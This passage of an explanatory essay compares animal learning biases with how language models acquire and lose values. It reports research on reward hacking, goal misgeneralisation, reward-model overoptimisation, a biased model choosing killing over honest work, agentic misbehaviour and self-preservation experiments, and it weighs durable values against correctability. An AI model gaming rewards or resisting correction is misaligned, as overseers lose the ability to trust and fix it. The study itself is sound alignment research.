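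Earlier training can still make a model harder to change. The same 500 million tokens had much less effect after 4 trillion tokens of training than after 49 billion, which is a little like a chick's window for imprinting closing because it has already imprinted. But a chick that has imprinted learns much less about other possible mothers, while a model keeps learning from whatever text it is trained on next. Later training can therefore matter as much as early training. Training on web text after safety text removed most of the protection, while an early language or opinion could affect later learning even when it no longer showed in the model's answers.

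So a developer who wants a value to last has some reason to teach it early, repeat it late in pretraining and reinforce it in post-training. The evidence for this sequence is indirect, because the final-text experiment measured refusals in small models and the opinion experiment covered only post-training.

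## Lessons that animals and models resist

Training can fail even when it begins early and the trainer is skilled. By 1961 the psychologists Keller and Marian Breland had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television. They used instrumental conditioning, in which the trainer rewards an animal for performing an action. Most of the training worked, but some animals learned the action and then gradually stopped performing it.

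### Pigs that stopped carrying coins

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each helping of food. The pigs learned quickly and at first worked eagerly. Over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take 10 minutes to move four coins about six feet, and so earn too little food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

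A raccoon had similar trouble. It easily learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go of it. When it had to put two coins in a box to earn food, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box for up to several minutes. In another display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About a fifth of them instead dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, usually only after the capsules had started to roll.

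The Brelands called this instinctive drift, meaning that a learned action gradually gives way to an instinctive one. Pigs root for food, raccoons may rub the shells off crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. None of these actions helped with the task, and all delayed the food. The Brelands concluded that trainers could no longer assume that animals learn any response to any cue about equally well.

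These are trainers' reports with few numbers and no comparison groups, and the raccoon was a single animal. But the same problem appeared in one pig after another, which is hard to attribute to chance, especially since the Brelands had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested that classical conditioning was responsible. Because the pigs had often handled coins shortly before eating, the coins came to signal food, and the pigs began to treat them as food. Burgos later simulated this with a small neural network in which the classically conditioned response could inhibit the rewarded action. The network lost rewards much as the Brelands' animals did, while a version without the inhibitory connection did not. If this account is right, the pigs learned two lessons from the coins that called for different movements.

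### Why rats struggle to press a lever to avoid a shock

After one or two shocks, a rat can learn to avoid more by jumping out of a box. Yet rats may fail to learn to press a lever for the same purpose after several thousand trials (Bond, 1984, *Avoidance, classical, and pseudoconditioning as a function of species-specific defense reactions*). The psychologist Robert Bolles explained the difference by what frightened animals do without training. A frightened rat flees, freezes or fights. Jumping out of the box is a way of fleeing, so the rat only has to learn that the box is dangerous. Pressing a lever is not one of these natural responses, and freezing prevents it.

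Bolles first proposed that shocks punish each unsuccessful reaction until only the successful one remains. But punishment seems to make freezing and fighting more likely, so he later put more weight on the animal's surroundings. A rat flees if it can see a way out and otherwise freezes.

Bond's experiments with two strains of rat support the idea of a competing reaction. Over 11 generations, breeders had selected one strain for avoiding shocks by running between two compartments when a tone sounded, and the other for doing this badly. The first strain also ran more when running could not prevent the shock, so its success did not depend only on the benefits of running. When the rats had to stay put to avoid a shock, the results were reversed. The second strain could evidently learn about danger, but tended to freeze.

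Bolles's theory goes too far in suggesting that consequences hardly matter. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues point out in *Avoidance learning* (2015) that rats learn to press a bar faster when this also lets them into a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. Rats can also learn to avoid a shock by rearing up on a running wheel, though much more slowly than by running on it. So animals can learn some of these lessons, but very slowly. Instinct can still work against an animal's interests. *Safety out of control* describes squirrel monkeys that kept pulling at a restraint when shocked, even though pulling brought more shocks.

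### Learning to ignore a cue

Animals can also be slow to learn what a cue signals if it previously had no consequence. In an experiment by Lubow and Moore, animals that had met a cue 10 times with no consequence later needed 26 trials to learn what it signalled, compared with 19 for a new cue. Psychologists call this latent inhibition, and they disagree about its cause (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018, *Human latent inhibition*). The animal may stop paying attention to the cue, or its memory of the uneventful trials may compete with its memory of the new ones. Changing the surroundings between the early exposure and the later training can weaken the effect, which suggests that the animal sometimes learns the new lesson but doesn't show it.

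The delay could also be reasonable. Suppose an animal hears a tone 80 times with no shock and then 20 times followed by a shock. A shock follows the tone in all of the last 20 trials, but in only 20% of the 100 trials overall.

Ignoring a cue differs from learning that it is safe. A cue that signals safety should reduce the fear or aversion that another cue produces, and *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* reports that merely familiar cues usually don't. But Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall (2021) found an exception in *Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning*. On each of eight daily trials, they gave rats the same flavour mixed with a different new one, without illness. The rats were then slow to learn an aversion to the familiar flavour, and adding it to another flavour they associated with illness reduced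 their aversion to that flavour. This resembles the learned safety that Kalat and Rozin proposed.

The effect is less certain in people. Of 59 studies that Byrom and colleagues reviewed, 52 reported some slower learning, but none had the controls needed to show that familiarity alone caused it.

### The same three obstacles in models

An animal may fail because it can't form a usable link, because another response interferes, or because it has learned to ignore the cue. Garcia's rats, which hardly linked tastes with shocks, are an example of the first.

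Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that a language model never writes, so the model faces something like a missing link. This probably happened with some of Liu and colleagues' one-sided models. A developer who can write good examples can get past this obstacle with supervised fine-tuning, which supplies the missing answer directly.

Competing responses have a closer counterpart in models. In the shipping task described earlier, a model sometimes quoted the charter it had read but still chose the cheaper crew. Like the pigs, it had learned the relevant lesson but acted on a different habit.

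The idea that models have a counterpart of latent inhibition is speculative. To test it, researchers could scatter a phrase through a model's pretraining text so that it predicted nothing, then count how many examples the model needed to learn that the phrase now predicted something. They could compare that count with the count for a model that had never seen the phrase.

### Elasticity

If pretraining gives a model strong habits, they might return after post-training, somewhat as rooting did in the pigs. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They distinguish resistance, in which a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, in which a fine-tuned model quickly moves back towards that behaviour when further training pushes against the fine-tuning.

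Their theory measures how well a model can compress a set of text. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, since −log₂(1/2) = 1, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Ji and colleagues derived a rule for what happens to this measure when a small amount of new data disturbs the model:

change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of that dataset

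If a model's pretraining text were 10,000 times as large as its alignment data, a disturbance would affect its fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same pull.

The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness. It also leaves out the order of training, because it treats the model as having learned all its data together. But in the experiment on the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, the same texts gave quite different results when their order changed.

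To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each one at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The difference was sometimes large (0.16 against 0.20 for one model on general instructions) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on questions about common misconceptions). A lower error doesn't necessarily mean going back was easier, because the earlier versions may have written more predictable answers.

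The rebound experiment used film reviews, among other data. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but lost this tendency faster once training on the negative reviews began. The decline then slowed. Both the fast drop and the later slowing were more pronounced in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

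The spring rule alone doesn't explain the faster drop, because under that rule more positive reviews should make the positive style harder to disturb. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the drop to a stronger pull back in models that are further from their pretrained state. But the negative reviews also taught the opposite style directly, so the models may have been learning something new rather than returning to their pretrained state. Training on unrelated material separates these possibilities better. De la Fuente and Conmy's fine-tuned model lost most of its improvement after training on ordinary requests that had nothing to do with self-preservation, which looks more like a return to its earlier behavior.

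Ji and colleagues didn't test models larger than 13 billion parameters or follow any model through its whole training. Elasticity also differs from instinctive drift because the pigs got worse while the Brelands were still rewarding the correct action, whereas these models changed only when researchers trained them on something else.

### Values that models defend against criticism

Some values may be harder to dislodge than others. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three Chinese developers. They took ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and wrote scenarios in which two of them conflict. In one, a country plans a dam that would give it control over its region but ruin ecosystems downstream.

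One version of the questions invited the model to criticise a particular value. GPT-4o scored each answer from −2 (strong criticism of the value) to +2 (strong endorsement).

| Value | Average score when invited to criticise | Models scoring zero or above |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | +0.79 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | +0.57 | 10 of 10 |
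| Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) | +0.24 | 5 of 10 |
| Security | +0.03 | 5 of 10 |
| Stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity, tradition | Below zero | 0 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the top four values as comparatively protected. But a low score under criticism doesn't always mean that the criticism changed a model's response. Power and conformity scored slightly below zero even when the question invited praise. The change in score between the two versions of the question would therefore measure resistance better than the score under criticism alone.

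The protection also depended on the kind of prompt. Self-direction kept its priority under criticism but tended to lose it when the model had to make an urgent choice. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern all their decisions, that value came first in all 20 tests, even when it was power, which Qwen3-Max had previously ranked last.

These results don't measure resistance to training, because the researchers changed only the prompts. The two kinds of resistance can differ. In Liu and colleagues' study, models that had reversed a political preference resisted instructions much better than they resisted fine-tuning. A value that survives a hostile question could therefore still be easy to remove by training.

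### Leaving material out of pretraining

A developer who wants to keep a model from learning something can remove it from the pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with information about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They aimed to protect models with publicly available weights, which anyone can train further.

The researchers first had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A simple program then passed any pretraining document containing at least two of these terms to a small classifier, which estimated whether the document contained the unwanted knowledge. The program cleared about 92% of the documents without the classifier, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least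 two of the terms.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering a subject out of the data. The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about that subject, with no observed loss of other abilities. They still resisted acquiring the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. Models with the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

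The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, so the method removes knowledge without making the model reluctant to use it. The stricter filter also removes harmless biology. The models were fairly weak, since the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the four-option questions correctly. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material.

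Values are probably harder to filter out of training data than facts. A model can hardly learn the details of a laboratory technique without reading about them, but it could pick up the idea of seeking power from histories, novels and office emails that never mention AI. Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the training data of a model of the same size and found only a small benefit after post-training.

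### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the same examples show both an unwanted trait and a useful one, so a developer can't filter out one without losing the other. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) keep the examples and add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. They fine-tune the model on the altered examples, then use it without the instruction.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated English questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" only before the Spanish examples, the resulting model reliably answered in French and almost never in Spanish. Adding a similar instruction to the French examples instead had the opposite effect.

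This might work because a model learns less from tokens it already predicts well. For each token, training raises the model's internal score for the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original size.

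Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. If a light already predicts a shock, an animal learns little about a tone that the experimenter adds to the light. The influential Rescorla–Wagner model, which Krypotos and colleagues describe, explains this by making learning depend on surprise:

change in the link ∝ outcome − what the animal already expected

Inoculation prompting seems closer to blocking than to latent inhibition, because the instruction predicts the trait during training and the model needs no earlier, uneventful exposure.

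Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd artistic tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each set but showed much less general misalignment. This may also explain why training on insecure code did little harm when the user in the examples wanted it for a security course, since the request already gave a reason for the bad code.

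The instruction has to describe the trait to give protection. One of similar form that only mentioned writing code gave none. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented facts worked only after this training.

The method can also suppress too much. In GPT-4.1, an instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of a second trait, writing in capitals, though this didn't happen in a Qwen model. More seriously, some prompts still drew broadly misaligned answers from the inoculated models, including prompts that merely said the model writes insecure code. The developer must also recognise the unwanted trait before training, or at least be able to describe it roughly.

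### Preventative steering

Preventative steering applies a similar idea inside the model. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Tan and colleagues cite as an alternative to their own, use persona vectors. To make one, they have the model answer questions under instructions to show a trait and then under instructions to avoid it, and subtract the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. During fine-tuning, they add the vector to the model's activity, so the weights don't need to change as much in that direction to fit the training data. They stop adding it when training ends.

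When Nadaf blocked a similar pattern during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Preventative steering supplies the pattern instead of blocking it, so Nadaf's result doesn't show whether steering has the same drawback.

Like inoculation, steering works only on traits that the developer has thought to look for. It is also only as precise as the vector used. If the pattern for flattery overlaps with the pattern for politeness, adding the flattery vector during training could interfere with both.

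### Slow to learn or impossible to learn

It is hard to make a lesson contraprepared in the strict sense that a language model never learns it. The model gives every possible continuation a nonzero probability, and a developer can always supply examples of an answer it wouldn't write by itself.

Filtering comes closest to making a lesson contraprepared, but the evidence concerns knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, which is a lot compared with most fine-tuning datasets but only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. No comparable result exists for a value. Inoculation and steering change what a model learns from one set of examples, but the experiments on them don't measure how many later examples, without the instruction or the vector, it would take to teach the trait. That number is N, the measure of preparedness used earlier, and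 it would have to rise by a very large factor for the trait to count as contraprepared.

For now, these methods at best make a model slower to acquire an unwanted value. Even wanted behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, can weaken when a model is later trained on arithmetic. If a method did make a value almost impossible to learn, developers would need to use it carefully, because they could not easily correct the mistake if they ruled out the wrong value.

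## When a learning bias no longer fits the environment

A learning bias can be wrong for an animal's or AI model's current environment, even if it once worked well. Biologists call the resulting harm evolutionary mismatch when natural selection shaped the bias and the environment has since changed. An animal may follow a sound rule and still blame the wrong cause. It may respond to an object that exaggerates or copies a cue that used to be reliable. Or it may face a new danger that it isn't predisposed to learn about. AI models make comparable mistakes, which makes it harder to give them lasting values.

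### Ice cream before chemotherapy

In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein tested whether children with cancer would blame a food for nausea that their drugs had caused. Some children ate Mapletoff, an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream, before chemotherapy that upsets the stomach. Others played with a toy before similar treatment. Another group ate Mapletoff but didn't get a nauseating drug afterwards (Roitman, 2022, *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*).

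*The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* (Curtis, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the 41 children. Two to four weeks later, only 21% of those who had eaten Mapletoff before a nauseating drug chose it, compared with 67% of those who had received such a drug without the ice cream and 73% of those who had eaten it without a nauseating drug. So the treatment had not put children off ice cream in general, and the flavour alone did not explain the low figure. Months later, Bernstein offered the children a choice between Mapletoff and another odd flavour, Hawaiian Delight. The affected children ate as much ice cream in total as the others but still avoided Mapletoff.

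Curtis and colleagues rate the study's quality as low, partly because of how it selected the children and its lack of blinding. But the result agrees with the animal research, and Bernstein later found much the same in adults.

Knowing the real cause doesn't prevent these aversions. Bernstein (1994), in *Development of food aversions during illness*, writes that they "seem to defy cognition" and that rats acquire them even when completely anaesthetised during and after the poisoning. A survey of people with food allergies suggests that nausea has a different effect from knowing that a food is harmful. People whose allergy caused nausea disliked the taste of the food. Those who got hives or mouth sores avoided it too, but still wished they could eat it.

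Aversions are most likely to form to new foods, but they can also form to familiar ones. Suka, Katsube and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer*, followed 243 adults through outpatient chemotherapy in Tokyo. Of these patients, 23% developed aversions, most often to rice or bread, followed by meat and greasy foods. Once patients began avoiding a food, they continued for the rest of the survey, although some earlier studies found that aversions faded within months. The survey relied on short questionnaires, so some of these dislikes may have had other causes.

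The children's bias was sensible, because nausea after eating a strange food is usually a reason to avoid that food. But a rule that works quickly and without reflection will sometimes cause an aversion to a food that wasn't responsible, as it did with the ice cream. The same rule led Seligman to blame the béarnaise sauce for what was probably stomach flu.

### Exaggerated and copied cues

A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. Around 1950 the biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck offered chicks various models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands drew about 26% more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that produces a stronger response than the natural one.

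The chick's preference for thin, red, high-contrast objects worked because the only such object in a nest was a parent's bill. Chicks never encountered anything redder and thinner than a real bill, so natural selection did not select against preferring such an object.

An evolutionary trap arises when a changed environment leads an animal to prefer an option that lowers its chances of surviving or reproducing, although a better one is available. To show that a trap exists, researchers must measure both what the animal prefers and how well it does there. Robertson and Hutto (2007) did this for olive-sided flycatchers in Montana. These birds nest in forest opened up by fire, and selective logging leaves forest that looks similar. The birds seemed to prefer the logged forest, but their nests succeeded only about half as often there as in burned forest, probably because the logged forest had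 more nest predators.

### Snakes, guns and cars

People supposedly learn to fear snakes more readily than guns or cars because, of the three, their ancestors encountered only snakes. Cars have existed for about five human generations. Mery and Kawecki's flies took about 15 generations to show a clear change in learning, under selection far stronger than traffic exerts on people. Humans are therefore very unlikely to have evolved a specific readiness to fear cars, but this doesn't show whether they learn to fear cars less easily than snakes.

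Some evidence suggests that learning biases can persist when they no longer fit the environment. In a 1981 experiment, Hugdahl and Kärker paired pictures with electric shocks, and the learned response lasted longer for snakes and spiders than for electrical outlets. The comparison is fair because outlets can also give shocks.

Most experiments with guns have found that people respond to them much as they do to snakes. In 2007 Flykt, Esteves and Öhman conditioned people to fear pictures of snakes or guns, then showed the pictures too briefly for people to recognise them. The learned response survived only when the snake or gun pointed at the viewer. Fox, Griggs and Mouchlianitis found in the same year that people spot a gun among harmless objects as quickly as they spot a snake. In 2020 Luck, Patterson and Lipp reported that telling people to expect no more shocks removed the learned fear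 of guns, snakes and spiders. That conflicts with the idea that conscious thought can do little to stop a prepared fear.

These studies measured attention and persistence more than ease of learning, and adults have already heard a lot about both guns and snakes. At most, the studies show that culture can produce a response that looks like an evolved one.

The rarity of car phobias is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most people ride in cars or walk past them every day without harm, and animals are slow to learn that a familiar, harmless cue has become dangerous. City dwellers rarely have such harmless encounters with snakes. Comparing how common the two phobias are therefore doesn't separate the effect of evolved readiness from that of harmless encounters.

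Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour as an agent may be a comparable case in AI, since its chat-based safety training did not clearly cover agentic situations.

### Why a mistaken aversion lasts

The earlier Bayesian example showed how a rat with a prior of 0.3 becomes 98% confident, at odds of about 43 to 1, that a taste causes illness after two pairings. Suppose the taste was innocent. If a harmful food causes illness about half the time, each harmless meal roughly halves the odds:

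odds after k harmless meals = 43 / 2ᵏ

| Harmless meals | Odds that the food is harmful | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 21 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 9 | 0.08 to 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.04 to 1 | 4% |

The rat needs ten harmless meals of the food before its confidence that the food is harmful falls below 5%. But a rat that always avoids the food never eats those meals, so it stays 98% confident for life. If it eats the food by mistake on one occasion in 20, it needs about 200 occasions to reach ten meals.

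A weaker belief doesn't solve this problem by itself. A rat that is only 75% confident that a food is harmful needs six harmless meals to unlearn the belief, but if 75% is enough to make it avoid the food, it will never eat them.

Avoiding a food also usually does the animal little harm, so it has no reason to reconsider. A child who refuses Mapletoff can have another flavour. The harm becomes clear when there is no alternative. Bernstein describes tumour-bearing rats that had come to dislike the only food available while they were ill. When she offered another, they ate nearly twice as much.

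Exaggerated and copied cues keep misleading animals for a different reason. A flycatcher that nests in logged forest gets bad results only weeks after choosing the site, and it never sees how a nest in burned forest would have done.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, whatever its reason for doing it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the resulting problem with a small agent that played the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

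Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Like the children who blamed the ice cream, it has linked an outcome with something that only accompanied the cause.

An agent running right will often touch the coin by accident, so a raw score can hide the mistake. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

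An agent's learning biases partly determine which goal it picks up. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their maze agents usually favoured shape over colour. So a developer can't assume that a bias seen in one set-up will hold in another.

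Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on problems with the correct answers in random positions.

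Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B also collapsed, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. In one case, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A.

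The habit even affected answers to a moral question. Mishra and colleagues asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The affected Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose killing in 84% of samples when killing was option A and in none when it was option B. A harmless-looking rule about letters had overridden the model's usual preference. The test used one question and a deliberately extreme flaw in the training data, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

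### Simple values that fit most of the data

A developer might hope that enough data would rule out such shortcuts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why this hope can fail. They use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, about how an ideal Bayesian learner chooses between a simple solution and a more complex one that fits better. Leaving out smaller terms, the result is:

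log odds in favour of the simple solution = C log n − E n

Here n is the number of training examples, C is how much more complex the intended solution is than the simple one, and E is how much lower its average error is. The second term grows faster with n, so the learner eventually prefers the intended solution, but only if E is above zero. With C = 50 and E = 0.01, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 54,500 examples.

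If the two solutions fit the data equally well, E is zero and the learner never comes to favour the intended one. More data of the same kind then strengthen its preference for the simple one. The CoinRun agent was in roughly this position. Running right seemed easier for it to learn than finding the coin, so training it on many more levels with the coin at the end would not have helped.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values are especially vulnerable to this problem because they involve so many exceptions and fine distinctions. A model that refuses every question about drug doses would handle most safety examples correctly, but it would also refuse the nurses who need an answer. The Gemini model that asked for clarification about everything probably made a similar simplification. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone may make it oversimplify more, since compression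 usually trades some accuracy for simplicity.

The theory describes an ideal learner, and ordinary training may not behave like one, though there is some evidence that it can. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small models first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one that fitted better. But nobody has measured C or E for a value such as honesty, so the formula can't predict how much data a developer would need.

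### Wedding parties and legal jargon

Misgeneralisation can happen even when every reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal a developer sets only approximates the intended one. A reward model is one such approximation, and training against it can produce the AI equivalent of the gull chick's red rod. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an early GPT model learned to steer text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt, because its reward model scored descriptions of weddings unusually highly.

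Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a proxy reward affects the true reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

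In the simplest method, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows a curve:

true reward = d (a − b d)

The distance between the new behaviour and the starting model's is d, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number a measures how fast the reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.2, and assumes for simplicity that the proxy's score rises by one point for each unit of distance.

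| Distance | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At a distance of 5, all the benefit is gone, although the proxy's score is twice what it was at 2.5. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different shape but also rises and then falls.

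A reward model learns from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, just as selection tested the chick's preference only on real bills. Training then searches for answers with extreme scores, where the proxy is least reliable. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model's proxy score on legal questions rose between the 15th and 45th training steps while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

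An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same bonus to every answer gives the wrong scores but still ranks the answers correctly. Harm comes from errors that favour particular features, such as length or jargon, and training can then exaggerate those features.

Developers can't avoid the problem just by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

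### Durable values are hard to correct

Much of the research on early training aims to make good values easy to acquire and hard to lose. If the developer chose a value badly, or the model learned a simplified version of it, the same training makes the mistake hard to correct.

Suppose a developer can install a value in a soft or a durable form. The figures below are invented.

| Form of the value | Chance that later training erodes it, if it is right | Chance that it survives correction, if it is wrong |
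|---|---|---|
| Soft | 30% | 10% |
| Durable | 5% | 60% |

If w is the probability that the value is wrong, the chance of a bad result is 0.30(1 − w) + 0.10w for the soft form and 0.05(1 − w) + 0.60w for the durable one. The two are equal when w is one third, so the durable form is better if the developer is more than about 67% sure of the value. But keeping a wrong value may do more harm than losing a right one. If it does ten times as much harm, the developer needs to be more than about 95% sure.

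Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents, most of them to seek one object and then another. The values an agent learned in the first stage often persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature, which resembles blocking in animals. This persistence would help a developer who got the first goal right but hinder one who needed to replace it.

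After Mishra and colleagues found the bias towards option A, they trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled answers. Some recovered, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing over honest work in 70% of samples when killing was option A.

Ideally, a value would survive training on unrelated material but change under deliberate correction. The documents in the self-preservation experiments seem to have had roughly this effect. This suits a developer who controls all later training, but it is a weakness in a model with publicly available weights, since anyone can override the value.

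Another option is to make only a few values durable, including a willingness to accept correction, so that a developer could revise the rest without resistance. But the model also needs some way to tell legitimate correction from misuse, and an error in that judgement would be as hard to change as the few durable values.

### Softer biases, varied training and re-testing

A softer bias reduces the evidence needed to correct a mistake but doesn't provide that evidence, as the example of the rat that is 75% confident shows. In reinforcement learning, a penalty can hold a model back from moving far from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It could keep a model from going past the point where true reward peaks, but it didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting model.

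Stopping at the right point also depends on how good the reward model is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Here too, more data of the same kind helps only slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the best achievable gain by about 41%.

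The evidence for varied training is better. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more often in tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In the formula for simple solutions, such examples raise E above zero. But it is hard to know what to vary. In hindsight, it is obvious that the coin was always on the right, but a set of safety conversations may contain hundreds of such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

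Doctors have tried redirecting the mistake instead of preventing it. *Overshadowing as prevention of anticipatory nausea and vomiting in pediatric cancer patients* explains that in overshadowing, which Pavlov first described, a strong cue reduces what an animal learns about a weaker one that appears with it. In *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, Mattes (1994) gave some of 209 patients a distinctive drink, sweet or smell before their first treatments, as a scapegoat. Those who came to dislike the scapegoat formed 30% fewer aversions to their normal food. Inoculation prompting is loosely similar, because an added instruction accounts for an unwanted trait in the training examples. Both methods require someone to foresee the mistake.

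Scheduled re-testing is the most direct remedy for errors that persist because nothing challenges them. A patient can try a small portion of the avoided food after treatment ends. After each stage of training, a developer can test a model again in situations where the intended value and its likely substitutes lead to different choices. For reward models, developers can collect new human judgements of the answers that the model being trained now writes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on such feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

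Tests of a correction have to include material that wasn't used to make it. Some of Mishra and colleagues' models regained their accuracy in mathematics but still favoured option A in other subjects. Two retrained copies of Llama 3.2-3B chose A for 76% and 72% of questions on topics such as biology and management, although A should have been the right answer to only about a quarter of them.

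## How far the comparison between evolution and AI training holds

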